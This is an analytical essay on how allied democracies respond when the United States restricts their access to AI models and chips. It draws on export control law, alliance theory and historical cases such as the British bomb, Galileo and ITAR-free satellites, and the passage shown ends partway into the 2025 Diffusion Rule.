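# How Allied Democracies Respond When the United States Restricts Access to AI

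## What allies depend on and how access can be cut

A few companies in the United States and China make the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most other countries, including the democracies allied with Washington, are customers. An ally can lose a tool that its hospitals, banks and cyber defenders use because of a decision it had no part in. This happened on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a licence to provide two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

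In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, describe two harms to a country that loses access to AI models. Its organisations lose a means of defence against attackers who use AI, and its firms fall behind competitors that still have the service. They call the security risk prospective rather than immediate, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, but the risk grows as the models improve.

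### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service depends on chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications, which people in the industry call the AI stack. A supplier state can restrict access to each layer in a different way, and the damage can take anywhere from minutes to years to follow its order.

American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). A government can cut off access by refusing to permit new shipments. The chips an ally has already installed keep working, so the effects build over months and years, as the ally cannot expand, replace old hardware or move to the next generation. A country that expects restrictions can also buy chips in advance. The Netherlands has leverage of its own through ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and Taiwan has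 leverage through the chipmaker TSMC. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) treats both as real but limited bargaining assets, because neither amounts to a full AI stack and because Washington faces more pressure to reproduce a foreign supplier's work at home as that supplier becomes more indispensable.

A data centre is a building full of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, with a power supply and cooling. If it is in an ally's territory and a domestic company runs it, a foreign government has few ways to stop it other than cutting off new hardware. If a foreign company runs it, that company's home government can give it orders. Many allies do much of their work on machines in another country's jurisdiction, because the United States and China control most of the world's compute (these chips and the data centres that house them).

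In the cloud layer, customers rent those machines over the internet, and Singh and Sengupta note that the European Union relies on American providers for this. An order to stop serving a customer would take effect as soon as the provider closed the account. The customer would lose everything it runs on the rented machines, not just access to a single model. Rules that keep data inside the country do not solve this. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, where the data sits on domestic soil, from data sovereignty, where the country also controls the technology that stores and processes it. A hospital's records can be localised and still sit on servers that an American company operates.

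At the model layer, security of access depends most on whether the user holds a copy of the model. With hosted access, the user sends queries to a model running on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the user cannot stockpile it. Chicago Policy Review contrasts this with a fighter aircraft, which stays largely as delivered, whereas the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what it does, who may use it and whether it is available. A supplier state can therefore take the milder step of giving an ally a weaker version, which the ally may find harder to detect than a cutoff. A full withdrawal takes effect at once. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that it usually leaves the customer without a contractual remedy, and that ordinary continuity plans had not covered it because they assume that the provider has failed, not that it is obeying the law.

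An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot switch off existing copies, so an ally can keep using the copy it has, though that copy will fall behind newer models. Several prominent open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future generations, leaving users with the versions they had already downloaded. An ally also needs servers to run the model, and if it rents American ones, it could lose access to them.

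Applications are the programs people use, such as a translation service, a fraud detector or a coding assistant. Domestic companies write many of them, but any that call a foreign hosted model for each answer stop working when the model does. Singh and Sengupta raise this problem with speech recognition and translation, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 businesses that had built the affected models into their production work had to stop mid-task. How long such a stoppage lasts depends on whether the developer built the application so that it can switch to another model.

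### Export controls, licences and deemed exports

Most such interruptions rely on export controls, which are laws or orders that require government permission, called a licence, before a technology is supplied to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules for commercial technology with military uses. A product can fall under those rules without needing a licence, and an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) warns readers not to confuse the two. A company can therefore sell a product abroad for years without a licence and then find that it needs one.

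The bureau can make that change by letter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes "is informed" letters as an informal tool the bureau uses to impose extra licence requirements on a particular exporter for particular products. Nvidia, the chip designer, received one in 2025 about sales to China. Because the letter goes to the exporter, a foreign customer may learn of it only when the service stops. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with its order in June 2026.

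The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any transmission out of the United States and the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export because the law treats the disclosure as if the technology had crossed the border. The bureau's *Deemed exports* guidance exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents, so a Canadian engineer counts as a foreign person on a temporary work visa but not with permanent residence. The June directive used this broad definition. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own staff.

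Hosted models fit these definitions awkwardly. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the form that a machine runs. Someone in Paris who asks a hosted model a question receives an answer, but neither the model's source code nor its object code. Woodward and Rogoyski write that foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export before, and that the directive stretched the doctrine. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible.

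Anthropic, which received the order, negotiated instead of asking a court to settle the legal question. The legal doubt is in any case little help to an ally in the short run, because no court can rule within 90 minutes.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Scholars of alliances have long studied this kind of dependence. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes how every member of an alliance must repeatedly choose between supporting its partners and holding back. Each member fears abandonment, where a partner fails to deliver when needed, and entrapment, where a partner drags it into a conflict over interests it shares only in part. (Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum.) Guarding against one increases the risk of the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that a state that backs its ally to keep it close may encourage the ally to take more risks,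 while a state that restrains its ally may lead it to doubt the alliance and leave.

Chip controls make allies weigh their access to American AI against their own companies' sales to China. If the Netherlands copies American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China, it strengthens its claim to American chips and models but pulls ASML, its most valuable company, into Washington's contest with Beijing. If it refuses, ASML keeps the sales, but Washington has a reason to give the Dutch lower priority for chips and models.

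By abandonment, Snyder means that a state reneges on a specific obligation to its ally. Chicago Policy Review notes that no single agreement established the transatlantic technology relationship, which grew out of security ties, trade and private investment. The United States could therefore cut off access that allies expected to keep without necessarily breaking a promise. An access guarantee would create the missing obligation, because the supplying state would promise not to cut an ally off, or to do so only under stated conditions. Washington might be slow to offer one because, according to Snyder, a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally.

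### Weaponized interdependence

Snyder's theory covers what allies fear, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines the source of the supplier's power. The paper opens with a case from May 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of them on foreign firms that might have no presence in America. European governments protested, but the sanctions still mattered, largely because of the American position in the global financial network.

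Farrell and Newman explain that position by how networks grow. A new participant tends to connect to whoever already has many connections. A service becomes more useful as more people use it, and the busiest intermediaries learn the most and so attract more business. Most traffic therefore ends up flowing through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

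A state with hubs on its territory also needs domestic institutions that let it give those hubs orders. Farrell and Newman's two case studies differ on this point. In financial messaging, the system through which banks instruct each other to move money, the United States and its allies together could both watch other states and cut them out. In internet communications, the United States could watch on its own but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut out.

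The June directive is the obvious AI example. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as closing a chokepoint. In Farrell and Newman's terms, it showed that export control law could give Washington the kind of institution for hosted models that it had lacked for internet communications. But their theory does not fully fit this case. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, where a refused buyer can go elsewhere. American leverage over allies therefore depends on how good the next-best model is and how quickly users can switch to it.

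Views also differ on what coercion leads to. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to encourage users to leave, and to leave faster if it is repeated. Farrell and Newman stress how hard a hub is to leave, since a challenger has to offer something better and persuade many users to move together. The two views are compatible if they describe different periods, and Farrell and Newman limit their claim about lock-in to the short and medium term. An ally could resent its dependence for years before it managed to reduce it.

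### Hedging, balancing and following the leader

International relations scholars long described two basic responses to a stronger state: balancing, which means arming or allying with others against it, and bandwagoning, which means lining up behind it. In the 2000s, they began using the term "hedging" for governments that did neither, at first mostly in Southeast Asia, where states were unsure what a rising China intended. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, considers hedging the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers when the future is uncertain.

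Scholars disagree about how to define hedging, which affects what counts as evidence of it. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, survey the competing definitions. Kuik's earlier work, which shaped the field, places hedging between pure balancing and pure bandwagoning, as a blend of engagement for gain and protection against loss. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper define it by the ambiguous signals a state sends about whose side it would take. Others doubt that the word adds much to "prudent diplomacy". Haacke and Ciorciari object to defining hedging as a blend because, if any mixture of engagement and protection qualifies, nearly every state is hedging all the time. They propose distinguishing balancing, which responds to a threat, from hedging, which manages the risk of a harm that may or may not come. Hedging also usually leaves room for productive relations with the state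 that poses the risk.

That narrower version fits U.S. allies with one adjustment. The states in the early studies were avoiding a choice between great powers, while Canada, Germany and Japan chose the United States long ago, remain its allies, and now have to manage a risk that comes from it. The term "hedging" has spread to allies anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* (2026) applies it to Canada and Europe, and quotes Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that allies need to "diversify to hedge against uncertainty".

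Hedging in AI means staying in the alliance and using American technology while paying for alternatives in case access fails. A health ministry hedges if it keeps its subscription to an American hosted model and pays to keep an open-weight model ready on servers it controls. If it bought only the subscription, it would be following the leader. It would be balancing if it treated the United States as a threat and joined others to build strength against it.

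The payment matters because governments can easily make declarations and later reverse them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Portugal ruled out buying American F-35 fighter jets in spring 2025 over doubts about American reliability, but had returned to the purchase by the end of the year. Motive also matters. By Haacke and Ciorciari's account, a subsidy meant only to give a national AI company a share of a growing market is gain-seeking rather than hedging, even if the minister announcing it talks about sovereignty. The same data centre can serve both purposes, which makes hedging hard to identify in budgets.

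### Technological solidarity

Allies are insuring against the failure of technological solidarity, the practice of sharing advanced technology with each other and aligning their controls towards rivals. The two depend on each other because a government that shares a sensitive technology wants to know that its partner will not pass it on, and a partner that gives up sales to a rival expects something in return. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of computers, semiconductors and machine tools to the Soviet bloc. Chicago Policy Review proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which allies with higher-tier access would accept common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on onward transfer in exchange for protection against abrupt withdrawal.

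Washington can keep asking its allies to restrict sales to China while also restricting what those allies receive. The June directive originally distinguished between Americans and foreigners, so it put hospitals in allied countries in the same category as rival armies.

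## 1946 to 2014: how allies answered earlier American technology denials

Between 1946 and 2014, the United States restricted its allies' access to nuclear weapons knowledge, large computers, satellite launches, accurate satellite navigation and satellite parts, either by withholding them or by attaching conditions. In each case at least one ally paid for a substitute, with mixed results.

### The British bomb

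Britain helped invent the atomic bomb, which the United States then refused to share. In 1941 British scientists were ahead, and their government showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge feared that its early research was "a dwindling asset", according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 pooled the two countries' efforts. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the promise, and it was not kept.

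In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies, with a maximum penalty of death. McMahon's original bill had offered some scientific exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating it and strengthened those who wanted secrecy. The stated reason for the ban was security, but *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history, adds that the Truman administration hoped to use its nuclear monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union and saw no American interest in helping Britain, the next most likely country to build a bomb.

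On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb despite the American refusal to share nuclear technology. They knew the country could not afford it, and the ministers in charge of spending were not at the meeting. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said of the bomb, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Prime Minister Clement Attlee kept seeking American cooperation during the work, so Britain was hedging rather than breaking with the alliance.

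Britain also had bargaining power, but gave it up early. Under wartime agreements the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and Britain received half the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American programme was critically short of it. In January 1948 Britain gave up the right of consent and let the United States have more uranium, in return for some technical information. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the British asked for full collaboration, but by Brown's account the Americans already had what they wanted from the earlier deal. Any remaining hope of full collaboration ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy.

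Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, less than six years after deciding to build one. Churchill, by then prime minister again, told the House of Commons that the programme had cost "well over £100 million" and that he expected it to bring much closer American cooperation (Hansard, 1952). Five days later, he conceded that the McMahon Act still ruled out full technical cooperation (Hansard, 1952). The following month, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, which left Britain a generation behind before its air force had received any atomic weapons.

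The British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954, and a UK Government factsheet dates the first successful British tests to 1957 and 1958. The United States reopened access in July 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act. The new treaty's preamble, printed in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons, which suggests that an ally with no programme would not have received the same terms. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* attributes the close relationship that followed to a mixture of British bluff and real design work. But Britain had possessed an atomic bomb since 1952 without gaining this access. Brown gives much of the credit to American alarm after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in autumn 1957, and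 to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's skill in using it.

The treaty came closer to an access guarantee than anything else in the five cases. It provided for the sale of a complete submarine reactor and the exchange of weapon design information. However, each government kept the right to judge whether a transfer posed an unreasonable risk, and either could end the exchange of information after ten years with a year's notice. Britain also gave up some independence. It had wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to influence American policy, but from 1958 it manufactured American designs as its own, and the London Review of Books concludes that Washington gained substantial power over British nuclear policy.

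### Large computers for France

France received less help than Britain because its government would not place its nuclear weapons under NATO. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made it policy to oppose new national nuclear forces outside NATO control. Weapon designers needed the fastest computers available, and American companies made them.

In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, written in late 1964, Rusk took the policy to mean that Washington should deny France anything that would significantly help it acquire an independent nuclear force, or that would make the United States look like a major supplier, and otherwise treat it as a friend. Two French requests were pending. Rusk wanted to approve 63 kilograms of enriched uranium, because a 1959 agreement covered it and a refusal would look like "reneging". He was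 undecided about two computers, and noted that no agreement between the governments covered them. Even a limited written commitment therefore gave an ally some protection when relations were poor.

American officials later refused to let France have advanced computers for weapons design. In an exchange of letters with the French minister Michel Debré, Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler cited both American policy and the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reviewed the matter for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1975 and found little basis for the treaty argument (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*).

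In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a national computer programme, partly in response to the American refusal. General Electric, an American company, had also taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964, and de Gaulle wanted independence from Washington in general. The government hoped to create an industry that could stand on its own. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, finds that the state instead became the industry's funder, entrepreneur and customer, and that the plan shrank into a state programme run like an arsenal.

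France successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 despite the refusal. Billaud, who worked on the bomb, blames much of the delay on French authorities, who gave thermonuclear research no support until 1966. He also credits a tip from a foreign source with speeding up the final stage.

The Plan Calcul did not meet the weapon designers' needs, however, and in the mid-1970s they were still trying to buy a CDC 7600, a large American computer. By then the Nixon administration had secretly begun to help the French nuclear programme, as the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes, but the old rule on computers still applied. In 1976 Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal might slow the French but would not stop them, since they could try to combine the smaller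 American computers they already had. He also hoped that approval would win French help in tightening controls on nuclear exports. IBM complicated the decision by objecting when it learned that a competitor might get the sale, because officials had told IBM in 1974 not to pursue the same business.

### Symphonie and Ariane

In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They wanted an alternative to Intelsat, the American-led international satellite organisation. AAAR (2014) describes the project as part of a French effort to counter American dominance of Intelsat by encouraging regional networks.

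The Europeans could build the Symphonie satellites, but they had to ask the United States to launch them after Europa, their joint rocket, failed. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that NASA's contract limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian uses. NASA launched them from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. They worked well but could not compete with Intelsat for paying customers. American officials had linked launches to the protection of Intelsat for years. In a document held by the National Archives, one official warned that launching an independent Canadian satellite would leave "no way to deny" the Europeans the same help.

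European governments had approved a new rocket, Ariane, in 1973 after Europa's troubles, so the Symphonie contract strengthened an existing case. Ariane's backers realised early that European government missions were too few to keep a production line busy and that they needed customers around the world. According to a recollection in the trade magazine Via Satellite, the first, in 1977, was Intelsat, the organisation that the American launch conditions had protected. That order made it easier to argue for Arianespace, the company set up to sell the launches. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and gave Europe a way into orbit that did not depend on NASA's terms, although it came too late for Symphonie.

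### GPS and Galileo

For years the United States deliberately gave civilians everywhere a less accurate Global Positioning System signal so that its own military would benefit most, though it never cut its allies off. It stopped degrading the signal in May 2000, ahead of schedule. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, attributes the decision partly to commercial users and partly to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe was planning. American officials feared that a degraded signal gave other countries a reason to build their own systems.

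This was a large concession to a system that did not yet exist, but Europe went ahead because the United States still controlled the improved signal and could degrade it again. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that President Jacques Chirac of France had warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects. It put Galileo's planned cost at 3.4 billion euros. Supporters also expected economic gains. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Galileo Project* cites a European Union estimate that equipment sales would create 146,000 jobs by 2025, 80,000 more than Europe would gain by relying on GPS.

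American officials first dismissed Galileo by arguing that nobody would pay for it when GPS was free, and then raised security objections. In December 2001 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to the EU's defence ministers that Galileo might use the same frequencies as a planned military GPS signal. In a crisis, NATO could then find it hard to jam an enemy's navigation without jamming its own. This was a real technical problem, and the European Commission replied that the two sides could solve it. Aviation Today (2002) reports that Germany moved from opposition to support because it saw political, strategic and economic value in a European system, and the EU launched the programme in March 2002. Via Satellite (2002) judged that the American objections had only strengthened European resolve.

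Galileo began its initial services in December 2016, more than 14 years later. It works alongside GPS, and ordinary phones use both.

### Satellites without American parts

The fifth case began with revelations that American satellite companies had shared rocket know-how with Chinese launch providers. Congress then moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, which also covers fighter jets and missiles. The change took effect in 1999, and national security was the reason given at a U.S. Senate hearing the following year.

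The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on munitions, covered an entire foreign satellite if it contained one controlled American component, as Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* explains. A French manufacturer that bought such a part therefore needed Washington's permission to sell its own satellite. Washington later applied a similar rule on American content to chipmaking machines.

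The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites with no American parts. It marketed them as "ITAR-free", and buyers could launch them on Chinese rockets without asking Washington, even though the American control was meant to keep satellite technology from China. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.

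American satellite makers lost business in these years, but there is no agreement on how much of that loss the rules caused. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, wrote that they won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* reports a smaller fall, from about 80 percent in the late 1990s to about 50 percent in 2000. Breaking Defense cites a CSIS figure of less than 30 percent by 2008. These sources count different things over different periods, and operators order so few large satellites that a handful of contracts can change the share sharply in one year.

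Estimates of lost revenue differ even more. The Space Review puts the loss since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, based partly on conversations with executives about contracts that had gone elsewhere. Breaking Defense cites an estimate of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009 from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body. Issue Number One gives almost the same figure, $20.8 billion, as an annual loss, which cannot be right, since Mowry put worldwide revenue from making satellites at $11.8 billion in 1998.

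It is hard to blame the rules for the entire decline because the world market was shrinking at the same time, as Mowry acknowledged, and Alcatel gained only about ten percentage points while American companies lost several times as many. The rules probably did real damage, but the larger estimates of that damage come from an industry that was lobbying to change them.

The US government eventually accepted much of the industry's view. In May 2011 the State and Defense departments told Congress that commercial communications satellites could be removed from the munitions list without threatening national security, as Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reports. According to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, the satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, 15 years after the restriction began.

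### CoCom and the Siberian pipeline

From 1949 the allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. Most NATO members belonged, and Japan joined in 1952. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses. A member that wanted an exception to sell a listed product to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others. No treaty bound the members, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

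CoCom controlled exports outside the alliance but did not guarantee that members would share technology with each other. Britain and France were members, but the United States still refused Britain nuclear information and France large computers.

In 1982 the United States tried to restrict exports further than its allies would agree to. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. West European companies were then supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences, according to his statement in the Reagan Library (1982). The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions*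 (1982) records that the State Department had opposed this extension in February, partly because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures.

The allies refused to comply. The European Community (1982) demanded that Washington withdraw the rules, and Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver. One of these companies, John Brown Engineering, was building 21 turbines in Scotland under a licence from General Electric. A newspaper report in Papers Past describes a Soviet freighter docking in Glasgow to collect the first six. Washington imposed penalties, but some officials worried that the harshest version could destroy John Brown, a company from a close ally. European governments had strong economic reasons to refuse. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Soviet pipeline orders might reach $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of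 the decade, enough to make the difference between prosperity and recession in some industries.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after talks on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher welcomed the decision and the talks (Hansard, *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*). The agreement let Washington back down without appearing to, but the European governments had already shown that they would protect their companies.

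### Why some substitutes worked

| What Washington restricted | The ally's substitute | Time and known cost | Was access restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons information, 1946 | British atomic and hydrogen bombs | Under 6 years to the first test; over £100 million | Yes, in 1958, with conditions |
| Large computers for French weapons design, 1960s | Plan Calcul | From 1966; designers still wanted an American computer in 1976 | Kissinger recommended an exception in 1976 |
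| Commercial use of Symphonie, 1970s | Ariane rocket | 1973 to first flight in 1979 | Ariane made it unnecessary |
| Full civilian GPS accuracy, until 2000 | Galileo | 2002 to 2016; planned cost of €3.4 billion | Yes, in 2000, before the EU launched Galileo |
| Satellites with controlled American parts, 1999 | ITAR-free satellites | A few years, at companies' expense | Eased in 2014 |

The successful substitutes had to meet a roughly fixed standard. A rocket has to put a satellite into the right orbit, and a navigation signal has to be accurate enough to steer by. Neither becomes useless when an American competitor improves. France's weapon designers, by contrast, wanted the fastest computer in the world, and American companies kept building faster ones.

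A substitute also had to replace every part that Washington controlled. Symphonie's satellites were a technical success, but the United States could set the terms because it supplied the rocket. Alcatel avoided such terms by removing every American component.

Alternatives to American technology also needed lasting funding. Ariane and the ITAR-free satellites found commercial customers abroad. The British bomb and Galileo had no such market to rely on, but governments wanted them badly enough to fund them for years. The Plan Calcul's founders wanted a commercial industry, but they depended on the state to buy its products.

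Building a substitute could change American behaviour before the substitute matched the original, as when Washington stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000. Britain's nuclear programme probably helped it regain American cooperation in 1958, and Kissinger argued in 1976 that refusing France a computer would achieve little. Washington had other reasons each time. These five cases are also a small and skewed sample, because allies that simply accepted a refusal built nothing famous and are easier to overlook.

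### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster than these earlier technologies. Developers replace frontier models within months, while Galileo took more than 14 years. A country that spent six years matching a 2026 model would still be far behind the frontier, as France was with computers. Britain's atomic bomb was outclassed within a month, but it could still destroy a city and so deter an attack. An old AI model loses more of its value, because a defender may face attackers using newer ones.

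Most of the earlier restrictions also let allies keep what they already had, unlike the withdrawal of a hosted model. France kept its American computers, and Alcatel could keep flying satellites it had sold. GPS is the closest parallel to a hosted model because the United States could degrade a service that people were already using. But GPS had a single, well-defined function, while people use one AI model to write software, translate documents and look for security flaws. No ministry can therefore specify a substitute as precisely as engineers could specify Galileo.

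Allied governments have also lost the defence they used in 1982. Britain could order John Brown to ship its turbines because they and the factory were in Scotland. It could give no such order in June 2026, when the AI company and its models were under American jurisdiction.

Other differences help allies today. Britain had to build its own bomb because nobody would give it one. An ally that loses access to American AI can have an open-weight model running as a weaker substitute within days, and decide separately whether to pay for a stronger one. American AI companies also want foreign customers, which the laboratories that built the atomic bomb did not have.

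## 2022 to May 2025: chip controls, from joint action to a ranking of allies

In October 2022 the United States set out to stop China buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It acted alone, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 it issued the Diffusion Rule, which limited how many AI chips most countries could buy and left 17 of the EU's 27 members off its list of favoured partners. The Trump administration dropped the limits in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply.

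### The October 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them or certain chipmaking equipment, and the bureau would refuse most applications. The bureau said it imposed the rules because China used such computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make the most advanced chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for.

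The bureau called the chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it with a multilateral one if an international regime adopted the same restriction. There was little chance of that because CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and has Russia as a member.

American companies designed nearly all the leading AI chips, so Washington could do much to restrict chips by itself. Restricting chipmaking equipment alone was harder, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American toolmakers. If a Chinese factory could replace a forbidden American machine with a Japanese one, the American company would lose the sale and China would lose very little. Park (2026) concludes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States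 cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make this equipment and the memory chips for AI computers.

The rules made one allowance for those allies. If a company from the United States or a friendly country owned a factory in China, the bureau would decide case by case whether to allow equipment exports to it, instead of presuming refusal. This mattered most to South Korea, whose memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix had large plants in China.

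### How American law reaches goods made abroad

The United States used the foreign direct product rule to extend its chip controls to chips made in Taiwan, which a law covering only shipments from American soil would have missed. The rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

Under the 2022 version, American law applied to a foreign-made chip only if two conditions were met. First, the chip had to be sufficiently powerful and either be the direct product of certain American software or technology, or come from a plant where a major piece of equipment was such a product. Second, the seller had to know that the chip was going to China, or into a product going there.

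If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and hires TSMC to manufacture it in Taiwan, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to ship the finished chip to Shanghai. The designer, the manufacturer and the buyer are all foreign, but the chip falls under American law because TSMC's factory relies on American machines.

President Reagan claimed comparable authority over foreign companies in 1982, and European governments ordered their firms to ignore it. It was harder for allies to do that in 2022. A chipmaker that defied Washington would risk losing the American tools, spare parts and software it needs to run its factory. Several allied governments also shared the American concern about China's military, whereas in 1982 Western Europe wanted Siberian gas.

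### What The Hague and Tokyo adopted

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more capable immersion machines, which print circuits by shining ultraviolet light through a film of water. ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, had never gone to China, because the Dutch government had withheld permission since 2019. Neither government named China in its new rules.

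Park reports that the decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and business leaders feared retaliation from Beijing and harm to firms with many Chinese customers. They had reason to worry, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and roughly two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's. Much of this trade continued under the controls because the rules still permitted sales of older machines, which Chinese factories were buying in large numbers.

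In October 2023 Washington went beyond persuasion and extended its own controls to two older ASML immersion machines, on the ground that they contained American parts, however few. It had once used the same reasoning to gain a say over French satellites. ASML then needed American permission to sell the machines to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the American restriction by introducing its own licence for both models. ASML went back to applying to The Hague, which could again decide on each sale.

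In December 2024 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment made abroad. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. The exemption rewarded both governments for aligning with the United States and gave them a reason not to relax their rules, since Washington could withdraw it.

This coordination worked in that the Netherlands and Japan gave up sales they would otherwise have kept. But it produced no common list like CoCom's and no promise that the two countries would receive American technology in return. It also depended on American consistency. In June 2026 Park described cooperation as difficult to sustain, partly because the Trump administration was divided over whether Nvidia should sell chips designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20. A Japanese minister will struggle to justify lost sales in China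 if an American company is still selling there. Park proposes that the United States acknowledge that its controls cost some allied economies more than others, and offset those costs.

### A licence requirement for the whole world

Despite the controls on China, Chinese buyers could obtain chips through other countries. In 2023 the Biden administration required licences for chips going to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. In its last days in office, the administration tried to set up a single system instead of responding to each new route separately.

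The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and set out who was exempt.

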